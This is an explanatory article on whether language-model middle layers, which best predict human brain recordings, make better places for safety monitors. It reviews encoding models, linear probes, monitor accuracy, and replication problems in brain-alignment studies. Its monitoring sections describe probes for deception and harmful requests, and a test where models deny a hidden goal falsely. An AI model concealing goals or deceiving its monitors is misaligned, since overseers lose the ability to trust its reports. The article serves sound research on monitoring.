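# Are the model layers that best predict brain activity a safer place to monitor a language model?

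## What are encoding models, layers and activation monitors?

Neuroscientists can predict part of a person's brain activity during a story from the numbers a language model computes while it processes the same words. The model's middle layers usually predict that activity better than its last layers. The question is whether this is a reason to monitor a model's middle layers for dangerous behaviour instead of its final output.

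Engineers could use the brain result in two ways. They could treat it as a hint about which layers to monitor, and attach an ordinary safety detector, built without brain data, to the middle of the model, where the match with brain activity is best. Or they could use the brain recordings to build the detector itself, by selecting which of a layer's numbers it reads. The second use is more ambitious, and evidence for the first does little to support it, so the two need separate tests.

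### How a transformer turns text into output

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what passes between the layers as a running vector, the residual stream. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network works on each token's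 vector by itself. In a simplified form of the notation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ₋₁ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, aₗ is the contribution of attention and fₗ that of the feed-forward network. The entries of hₗ are the layer's activations.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information present in a middle layer may still be there in the last one. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information written by earlier layers, perhaps to free up space. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether the last layer has lost what a middle layer held.

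Their framework also implies that rotating the whole activation vector, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single entry therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and information is stored in directions, which are weighted sums of many entries.

Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 31 of an 80-layer model is at 39% of depth. "Middle layers" are the ones between the first few and the last few.

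At the top of the stack the model converts its last vector into a prediction:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the last layer's vector, norm rescales it, and the matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the rescaled vector gives every token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

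"Final output" can therefore mean the last layer's activations, the logits or the generated text, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The logits are weighted sums of the rescaled last activations, so they can keep most of the information in those activations. The text keeps far less because it records only one token from each set of logits. If "yes" and "no" were nearly tied, for example, the answer wouldn't show it.

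A monitor can use any of the three. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, included a detector that uses next-token probabilities. It compares the log-probability of an admission with that of a denial after the model is asked, for example, whether it responded truthfully. A middle-layer detector that outperforms a reader of the text may still not outperform a detector that uses the logits, or the same kind of detector on the last layer. Only the comparison with the last layer isolates the effect of depth.

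### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of what a person hears or reads. The features here are a language model's activations for the same words. In its simplest form,

y = w · h + ε

where y is the signal at one place in the brain, h is the vector of activations from one layer, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and ε is the noise left over. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing*, used this method early on to compare layers. It has since become the standard one: López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent brain-imaging studies and found that 22 relied on it.

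*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) follows a typical procedure. Three people had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The researchers fed the same stories to language models, with at least 256 tokens of context for each word, and extracted the activations from each layer. They then fitted weights to predict the response at each of roughly 90,000 points in a participant's brain, using copies of the activations delayed by one to four scans because the blood signal lags behind the words. The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on recordings they had not used for fitting. Repeating the procedure for every layer gives a curve of score against depth, which peaks between 40% and 70% of the way through their language models.

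A layer can supply thousands of activations, and with that many weights an ordinary regression would fit the noise in its training data. Ridge regression guards against this by penalising large weights. It chooses w to minimise the squared prediction error plus α times the sum of the squared weights. Researchers set α by trying several values on data left out of the fit. For example, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) tries values from 0.0001 to 10,000, after first compressing the activations to 100 components.

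Researchers record the brain signal with one of several methods, which the review *Linguistics and human brain* compares. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which locate activity to within millimetres but lag it by several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields of neural currents from outside the head, with millisecond timing but a less certain location. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical potentials from electrodes surgically placed on the surface of the brain. It is precise in time and place but limited to patients and to the spots where the electrodes lie. Cheng and colleagues used ECoG data from nine people and a single 30-minute podcast.

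None of these signals repeats exactly when a person hears the same story twice. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect encoding model could reach despite that variability. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, estimated it from ten playings of one story, with the formula

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise / (N × signal))

where N is the number of playings, and "signal" and "noise" are the explainable and unexplainable parts of the variance. If the noise were nine times as large as the signal, ten playings would give a ceiling of 0.73, and a raw score of 0.36 would be about half of the maximum. Dividing scores by the ceiling helps to compare recordings of different quality. It cannot change which layer does best at a given point in the brain, because every layer faces the same ceiling there.

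According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a good prediction score means that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. The score alone does not identify which information.

### Probes and monitors

A monitor, as Hollinsworth and colleagues use the word, is a trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. Many monitors work on text. A guard model, for example, is a separate language model that reads a conversation and generates a safe or unsafe label. A probe works on activations instead. The simplest type, the linear probe, is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at one token:

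p = σ(w · h + b)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant that shifts the score up or down. To train the probe, engineers collect labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, run the model on them, and adjust w and b until p is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. They then choose a threshold and flag any p above it. Probes for whole conversations average the score over tokens or learn how much each token should count.

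In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of the model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google has since deployed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open model, to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. They chose that layer by cross-validation, comparing early probes on data left out of training, and used no brain recordings. Their probes needed about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar accuracy, because the monitored model had already computed the activations.

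Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless requests the scores 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

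A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in use, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a working monitor needs a threshold that produces few false alarms. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues judged best had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes conversations set off an alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. When high-stakes conversations are rare, most alarms are false even at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 100 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 43 correct ones.

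### The same readout with different targets

The formulas for the encoding model and the linear probe are the same apart from the logistic function and the constant. Both compute a weighted sum of the entries of the same residual stream vector h. The encoding model's weights are fitted to predict a brain signal, and the probe's to predict a label such as "deceptive". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces the idea of training a model to read a system's internal representations to neuroscience, from which machine-learning researchers later adopted it.

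Because encoding models and monitors share a form, a result about brains could plausibly carry over to monitors, but it could also fail to. For example, a layer might have just two activations, one that tracks how emotional a story is and one that tracks whether the model's latest statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation. If a brain region responds only to emotion, the encoding model puts all its weight on the first activation. The encoding score would be just as high without the second activation, which is the one a deception probe needs.

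Linear readouts have weaknesses whatever their target. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists several that neuroscientists have met when reading features from brain activity. The weights may pick up something merely correlated with the target, a linear readout may be too simple for the way the system stores the information, and success does not prove that the system uses the information. For a monitor, the first problem is the most serious, because the correlation can vanish when the kind of conversation changes. Whether the model uses the information matters less, because a flag can be right even if nothing downstream in the model depends on what the probe found.

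### From a brain match to a safer monitor

The argument that would take someone from brain recordings to a middle-layer monitor has four steps.

1. Middle layers predict brain activity better than the last layers do.
2. They do so because they hold a richer representation of meaning.
3. That meaning includes what a monitor needs, such as signs that a request is dangerous or that an answer is false.
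4. Reading the middle layers is therefore safer than reading the final output.

Encoding experiments can directly test the claim about predicting brain activity. The claim about meaning is one of several possible explanations for their result. Cheng and colleagues defend it against the view that models resemble brains because both predict upcoming words. López-Cardona and colleagues start from the hypothesis that if intermediate layers hold the most robust and general features of language, those layers should also match the brain best. A good match at middle depth would fit this hypothesis, but something other than richer meaning could also produce it.

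Establishing the third step requires labelled examples of dangerous requests and false answers, and probes at several layers of the model. Recordings of people listening to podcasts cannot establish it.

The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it is bad. Engineers can train probes at every depth and compare them without any brain data. If the middle-layer probes perform best, they are the better choice regardless of the brain data, and the brain result would be useful only as a guide to where to look first. Building the brain recordings into the detector would make sense only if the particular directions that predict brain activity, called the brain-predictive subspace, carried the information the monitor needs. It would not be enough for that information to be elsewhere in the same layer.

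Three experimental tests give "safer" a measurable meaning. A monitor can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest test of a readout is whether it catches a larger share of the cases that matter at the same rate of false alarms. By this standard, the probe did worse than the text monitor in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, catching 43% against 55%. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

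A readout may also depend less on the model's output. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a case in which two models deny having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of the denials is true. A monitor given only the text of the denials can't distinguish the true one from the false one, but the activations behind them may differ. A probe that responds only to the wording of a conversation fails this test, however high its AUROC on other data.

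Finally, the readout should stay accurate when the data or the model's training changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones. Further training of the watched model can also alter the activations that a probe's weights were fitted to. A text monitor also has trouble with unfamiliar conversations, but it does not depend on how the watched model represents information internally.

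## How firm is the finding that middle layers predict brain activity best?

Most studies that compare a model's layers find the highest encoding score before the last layer. The pattern appears in fMRI and MEG recordings and in several languages. But the peak can fall from 9% to about 75% of the way through a model. On some widely used datasets, features as simple as a word's position in its sentence predict brain activity almost as well as the model does.

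### From the first reports to the replications

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the finding to fMRI work by Jain and Huth (2018) and by Toneva and Wehbe (2019). Caucheteux and King (2022) extended it to MEG and to far more people. They found that the intermediate layers of transformers match brain activity better than the input and output layers do. Their samples were 100 people for fMRI and 95 for MEG, according to the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025) in *Open reviews*.

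Later replications used newer models. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. The researchers looked for brain regions that respond consistently to a concept in all three formats, and predicted activity there from 15 models, from GPT-2 to the Qwen2.5 family. Middle layers typically predicted it best. Some of these regions respond only weakly to language, so the middle-layer peak does not seem limited to the brain's language areas.

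*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The main models were versions of BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads the text on both sides of each word. Middle layers again predicted brain activity best, but the brain areas a layer could predict barely changed with depth. BERT's activations also did not consistently predict brain activity better than static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. These results suggest that much of the predictive accuracy comes from information about individual words that every layer holds, and that the middle layers add a limited amount to it.

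López-Cardona and colleagues concluded that the 25 studies in their review support an advantage for intermediate layers. But many of these studies reuse the same recordings, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 studies with separate recordings would. Five of them, including the one by Ryskina and colleagues, use scans that Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Three others share one set of podcast recordings.

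### How wide is the middle?

The location of the peak depends on the model and on how researchers record the brain. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the clearest model to compare across studies because so many groups have used it. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports that the model's fMRI score peaks at layers 20 to 24. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) puts the peak at layer 21 for nine people reading one set of short passages, and at layer 16 for six people reading another. Zhou and colleagues found it at layer 7 using MEG. The latest of these peaks is in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, which used data from three podcast listeners and found the peak about three-quarters of the way through OPT, a family of open models from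 Meta.

| Source | Recording | Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* | fMRI, podcast stories | OPT, several sizes | depends on size | about 75% |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* | fMRI | GPT-2 XL | 20–24 of 48 | 42–50% |
| Feghhi and colleagues | fMRI, short passages | GPT-2 XL | 21 and 16 of 48 | 44% and 33% |
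| Zhou and colleagues | MEG, chapters of a novel | GPT-2 XL | 7 of 48 | 15% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MEG, chapters of a novel | Llama-2 7B | 3 of 32 | 9% |

Zhou and colleagues call their best layers intermediate, but layer 3 of 32 is one of the first few. In their experiment, eight people read one chapter of a Harry Potter novel and four read another, with each word on the screen for half a second. Two of the researchers' choices may explain the early peak. First, they chose the best layer by averaging the correlation over all words and all time windows. Those windows include a response at the back of the brain 75 to 100 milliseconds after a word appears, which they attribute to seeing the word. Early layers are still close to the identity of the individual word, so they should predict that response well. Second, the models received only the 19 preceding words as context, compared with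 256 to 512 tokens for most words in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, which leaves the upper layers less to add. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two choices.

### Larger models and later brain activity

The best-predicting layer also differs between model families. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Meta's LLaMA models predicted brain activity best in relatively early layers, and their scores then declined slowly. For their best combined encoding model, the researchers used layer 18 of the 60 in LLaMA-33B, 30% of the way through the model. They suspect that LLaMA scored slightly better than OPT because it was trained on more text (1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 180 billion), but they don't explain why its scores follow a different pattern across layers.

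In all four model families tested, the layer that best predicted brain activity was proportionally earlier in larger models. The evidence comes from models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters and from electrodes on the brains of epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through. In the largest, with 20 billion, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter.

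Published peaks fall at both a quarter and half of a model's depth, which complicates choosing a monitoring layer from brain data. In an 80-layer model, those depths are layers 20 and 40. The models that companies now need to monitor are also much newer than the ones in these comparisons. If the best-matching layer keeps moving earlier as models grow, it may lie well before the middle of a very large model.

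The best layer may also depend on when researchers measure the brain. Goldstein and colleagues reported that deeper layers match later brain activity, one of several results that Yang and colleagues cite as evidence for a shared hierarchy. The podcast recordings partly fit this pattern. The smallest GPT-Neo model best predicted a speech area in the temporal lobe about 25 milliseconds before a word began, and frontal language areas about 350 milliseconds after it began. The temporal area also matched earlier layers than the frontal areas did. With the 20-billion-parameter model, the same ordering of layers appeared only among the electrodes that were best predicted by layers in the first half of the model.

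The slow fMRI signal blends these stages, so the layer that best predicts it reflects a kind of average over them. Yang and colleagues searched their fMRI data for a systematic shift in the best layer, from earlier to deeper, across the cortex and found little sign of one. Either the hierarchy is weak or fMRI is too slow to show it.

### A result without a middle peak

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) found a different pattern in eight decoder-only models, which read from left to right and predict the next token, as nearly all current chatbots do. Their encoding scores rose steadily with depth, and most peaked at the final layer, although a few peaked at a middle layer. The best model, OPT-2.7B, had a raw correlation of about 0.21, or 0.65 after dividing by a noise ceiling of 0.32.

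The choice of recordings can't explain the difference. Parra used recordings of six people reading 243 sentences in a scanner, taken from data published by Pereira and colleagues. Feghhi and colleagues analysed the same number of sentences and readers from that source and found that GPT-2 XL, which Parra also tested, predicted brain activity best at layer 16 of 48.

The way Parra divided the data is a likelier explanation. The sentences came from passages of three or four sentences each. Parra repeatedly fitted the regression on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the other 20%, but does not say whether sentences from the same passage were kept together. Brain signals drift slowly, so activity is similar for two sentences from one passage partly because the person read them within seconds of each other. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the regression can score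 well just by identifying the passage.

Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best and its middle layers worst when they shuffled sentences between training and test data, but that the middle layers scored best when they kept passages whole. On the set of 243 sentences, the correlation between the two layer-by-layer score curves was −0.76. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found the same reversal when they averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, as Parra did.

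Shuffling would explain the high scores of Parra's last layers but not the low scores of the first ones, so something else probably differs. For example, Parra applied the same small ridge penalty to every layer, whereas Feghhi and colleagues tuned the penalty on separate data. Parra also selected the most reliable tenth of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) in a set of anatomical regions, while Feghhi and colleagues used the brain's language network.

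Parra ran a second comparison that uses no regression, so it needs no split between training and test data. It measures whether sentences that a model represents as similar also evoke similar brain activity. For OPT-2.7B, this match was also highest in the final layers. But neighbouring sentences in a passage resemble each other in both the model and the scans, so the same problem could inflate this measure too. Until someone repeats the analysis with whole passages held out, the result is weak evidence against a middle peak.

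### How much of the score is about language?

The splitting problem has also affected better-known results. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, using shuffled splits. They reported that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best and accounted for all of the explainable variance in one set. Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets with a baseline that contains no language. It gives similar numbers to moments that are close together in a passage and unrelated numbers to different passages. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. With contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline scored zero by design, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

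Contiguous splits do not remove every confound. The researchers therefore asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could reproduce, using the formula

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

where R² is the fraction of variance that a regression explains in held-out recordings. Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 5% of the variance, the simple features explain 4%, and the two together explain 5%. GPT-2 XL then adds one percentage point out of its five, and the share is 80%.

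The simple features were position within a passage, sentence or story, and the rate at which words arrive. For the Pereira data, the researchers also included static word vectors. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL, with the shares measured under contiguous splits.

| Dataset | People and task | Best layers, shuffled | Best layers, contiguous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (fMRI) | 10 people reading passages | early and late | middle | over 85% |
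| Fedorenko (ECoG) | 5 people reading sentences | later middle | early middle | over 80% |
| Blank (fMRI) | 5 people listening to stories | later middle | early | nearly 100% |

GPT-2 XL significantly improved on the simple features in only about 3% of voxels in the Pereira data, 5% of electrodes in the Fedorenko data and none of the brain regions in the Blank data. Feghhi and colleagues had earlier found that word position alone performed 91% as well as GPT-2 XL on the Fedorenko data, with a standard error of 8 percentage points across the five participants.

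That figure is easy to overinterpret. The Fedorenko sentences are all eight words long, many share a similar structure, and activity at many electrodes rises as a sentence goes on. Hadidi and colleagues note that this rise may reflect the reader building up the sentence's meaning. If so, a position feature would predict activity because it correlates with something linguistic, and the data aren't enough to separate the two.

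Correcting the error makes the middle layers look better on the Pereira data, where they had previously looked worst. It does not help them on the Blank data, where early layers predict brain activity better. But Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted the Blank recordings no better than chance, so the ranking of its layers on that data probably means little.

### Stricter controls

Xiao Jia of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, went further in two analyses of mostly the same data. The analyses cover recordings from inside the skull of people watching films, ECoG from podcast listeners and MEG from people hearing stories. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Jia required each model's real activations to predict brain activity better than the strongest of a set of decoys. Some decoys were random numbers with the same dimensions or the same smoothness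 over time as the real activations. Others were activations shifted in time, computed from reordered text or assigned to the wrong layer.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, May 2026) reported that none of 146 results passed this test. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, June 2026) covered more combinations of model and layer for the film and podcast recordings, and 67 of its 432 results passed. Of those, 26 came from the last layer, 23 from a middle layer and 18 from the embedding layer, the word vectors at the bottom of the model. Decoys with permuted layer labels also did at least as well as the real activations on average. On these data, the choice of layer made no measurable difference.

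This does not refute the middle peak, because the scores were so low. After averaging within participants, the mean correlation in the June analysis was 0.006 for the film recordings, 0.003 for the podcast and about zero for MEG, and all three intervals included zero. When the layers barely predict the signal, their ranking is mostly noise. The choice of recording sites may partly explain the low scores. The ECoG work on model size used only 160 electrodes that a preliminary test had shown to be sensitive to language, while Jia averaged over a broader set.

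The test is also strict. If the real activations and eight decoys were all equally good, with independent errors, the real ones would win one time in nine, or 11%. The observed rate in June was 16%. Jia acknowledges that such controls can absorb genuine language-related signal. However, when Jia planted artificial signals in the data, the method detected them once they were strong enough, so the low scores are not simply due to a software fault.

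### Replies to the criticism

Nastase, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues, agreed that shuffled splits are a mistake but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. In a spot check, he confirmed that Caucheteux and King had used contiguous splits and that Huth's group typically tests on new stories. The published paper supports him, because Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 encoding studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one.

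Nastase also objected to the three datasets. They contain few people, and two of them use short texts instead of natural stories. The analysis includes only voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Such voxels may respond strongly to every sentence, which would leave little variation for a model to predict. Feghhi and colleagues concede that with many hours of recordings per person, the gap between simple features and a language model may be much larger.

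The podcast data behind *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* meet most of these objections. They include about 20 hours of natural stories per person, and the researchers tested their encoding models on stories they had not used to fit them. They also removed an extra 80 seconds of data from the start of the test scans, where they had found an artefact. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a similar confound at the edges of fMRI scans, where features that encode only position track the measured response well. After the researchers trimmed the edges, an interpretable model built around word meaning still predicted the responses about as well as layer 24 of GPT-2 XL. Story data therefore seem to contain a signal about meaning that this artefact doesn't explain. This is little evidence about depth,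 however, because the researchers chose layer 24 from only three candidates (12, 24 and 36).

### How large is the gap, and does the order of layers survive?

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* reports scores for GPT-2 XL at six depths. The mean correlation with fMRI responses rises from 0.195 at layer 4 to 0.304 at layer 24, then falls to 0.261 at layer 36 and 0.198 at layer 44. The scores don't include the last layer, but layer 44 is at 92% of the model's depth. The variance explained, approximately the square of the correlation, drops from about 9% at layer 24 to 4% at layer 44. The 95% interval around the peak is 0.278 to 0.342, so noise is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.198. The fall is also not a general loss of quality in later layers, since Cheng and colleagues found that the last layer is always the best at predicting the next token.

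The middle layers still predict best with contiguous splits, and on the Pereira data they do so only with those splits. A harder test is whether they keep their lead after controlling for simple features. Feghhi and colleagues and Hadidi and colleagues focused that analysis on each model's best layer, so their main results don't answer this question. In their datasets, simple features reproduced at least 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained. In the other fMRI data, the explained variance falls by a little over half between layers 24 and 44. If simple features played as large a role there, the entire drop could occur because late layers hold position, word rate or word identity in a form that a linear regression recovers less easily. The drop could also come from a loss of information about meaning in context, as the argument for a middle-layer monitor assumes. Researchers could distinguish these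 explanations by fitting the simple features first and then plotting how much each layer adds.

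## Why do middle layers predict the brain better than the last layer?

The best-supported explanation is that a language model builds general features of the text in its early and middle layers, then uses its later layers to turn those features into a prediction of the next token. Brain activity resembles the features more than the prediction. Middle layers also do better than the last layer on many ordinary text tasks, so their advantage in predicting brain activity looks like part of a general one.

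### Shared prediction or shared features?

Many neuroscientists have attributed the match between models and brains to a shared goal. According to predictive coding theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they might develop similar representations. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested this on fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. They could predict brain activity better from a model's activations when they added information about words further ahead in the story.

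In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) proposed instead that predicting the next word is one of many tasks that force a system to learn general features of language, such as topic and parts of speech, and that the brain may need those features for reasons other than prediction. They compared 97 representations from language models, translation systems, word vectors and other language software, using fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories.

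A representation's encoding score correlated at 0.85 with how well it predicted the next word. This is consistent with the brain and the model both predicting upcoming words, but doesn't establish it, because the score correlated about as strongly, at 0.86, with how well the representation predicted the other 96 representations. The score also correlated at 0.78 with how well the representation predicted the internal states of an English-to-German translation system. That correlation isn't evidence that the listeners were translating the stories, since none of them spoke fluent German.

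Comparing layers helps to separate the two explanations, because a language model's last layer is the best at predicting the next word. If shared prediction explained the match, that layer should predict the brain best, or at least add something that other layers lack. Antonello and Huth tested this in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They fitted one encoding model to the layer with the best average score (the 9th, at 75% of depth), one to the last layer and one to both, and calculated

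unique contribution of layer 12 = R²_both − R²_layer 9

Adding the last layer made the predictions slightly worse on average, and it made no significant contribution anywhere in the cortex. The 9th layer explained some activity that the last layer didn't, although the two layers explained much of the same activity.

Antonello and Huth conclude that encoding scores don't currently support the theory, but the brain may still make predictions. They accept that fMRI may be unable to detect them, and that the brain might predict ideas instead of exact words.

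Some researchers have reported a more direct sign of prediction, in which features of a word predict brain activity before the listener hears the word. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on a reanalysis by Schönmann and colleagues, explains how this can happen without the brain predicting the word. Neighbouring words depend on each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so features of the current word carry information about the next one. Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain activity with vectors for the current word and with a description of the current sound, neither of which can anticipate later words. Both showed the same apparent signs of prediction.

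Brain activity depends partly on how surprising a text is, but this doesn't imply that the layer best at predicting words should match the brain best. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, analysed scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. They described each sentence by its average surprisal (the negative log-probability a model gives to each word) and by features from layer 12 of 26 in Google's Gemma 2 2B (46% of depth). In brain areas that respond most to hard sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal and features together. In areas sensitive to abstract or concrete meaning, adding the features improved predictions substantially.

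### Next-word prediction at each depth

Cheng and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of the two explanations across layers. They used the recordings described earlier, from three people in an fMRI scanner and nine with ECoG electrodes. They tested six language models (three sizes each of OPT and Pythia, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters) and three speech models, which take sound as input. The speech models were two versions of WavLM and the encoder of Whisper, the part that turns sound into features.

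Only the last layer of a language model normally produces next-token probabilities. To measure surprisal at the other layers, the researchers fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the last layer's, then ran the model's usual output step on the result. In all six language models, surprisal fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the last layer. Encoding scores peaked earlier, at 33% to 75% of depth depending on the model, though the researchers summarise the range as 40% to 70%.

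If surprisal accounted for the encoding scores, their rank correlation would be close to −1, because lower surprisal would go with better brain prediction. Across the layers of the language models, it was −0.63 for fMRI and −0.31 for ECoG. With the speech models included, it was −0.53 for fMRI and +0.21 for ECoG, and the positive ECoG correlation is the opposite of what the prediction account implies.

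### What is intrinsic dimension?

Cheng and colleagues found that a geometric property of each layer, its intrinsic dimension, tracked the encoding scores more closely. When a sheet of paper is crumpled into a ball, locating a speck on it takes three coordinates, but an ant on the sheet can walk in only two independent directions, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, a layer's activations may be lists of thousands of numbers, but the lists that real text produces fill only a thin, curved part of the space of possible lists. The layer's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in that part.

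Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points, where each point is one text's activations. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d, so

(distance to neighbour 2k) / (distance to neighbour k) ≈ 2^(1/d)

On a line, you have to go twice as far to reach twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet you have to go 41% further, and in ten dimensions only 7% further. Cheng and colleagues applied an estimator called GRIDE to 10,000 short passages per model. It finds the dimension d that best fits such distance ratios.

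In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension in five language models with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each activation vector had 4,096 entries, but the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension began to peak at layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20 (about 20% to 63% of depth). In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23 (53% to 72%).

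The peak seems to reflect something the model has learned about language, because it was absent in untrained models and largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words. At about the same depth, probes began to do reasonably well on tests of grammar and meaning. The high-dimensional layers of different models also predicted one another, as they would if the models had learned similar features.

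### Intrinsic dimension against surprisal

The table shows where intrinsic dimension and encoding scores peaked in the models Cheng and colleagues tested. In every model, intrinsic dimension peaked within four layers of the encoding peak for both kinds of recording.

| Model | Layers | Highest intrinsic dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (67%) | 9 (75%) |
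| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 (63%) | 17 (71%) | 15 (63%) |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 (63%) | 29 (73%) | 24 (60%) |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) | 6 (50%) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) | 11 (46%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 11 (34%) |
| WavLM base-plus | 12 | 9 (75%) | 10 (83%) | 7 (58%) |
| WavLM large | 24 | 20 (83%) | 19 (79%) | 22 (92%) |
| Whisper large (encoder) | 32 | 30 (94%) | 32 (100%) | 31 (97%) |

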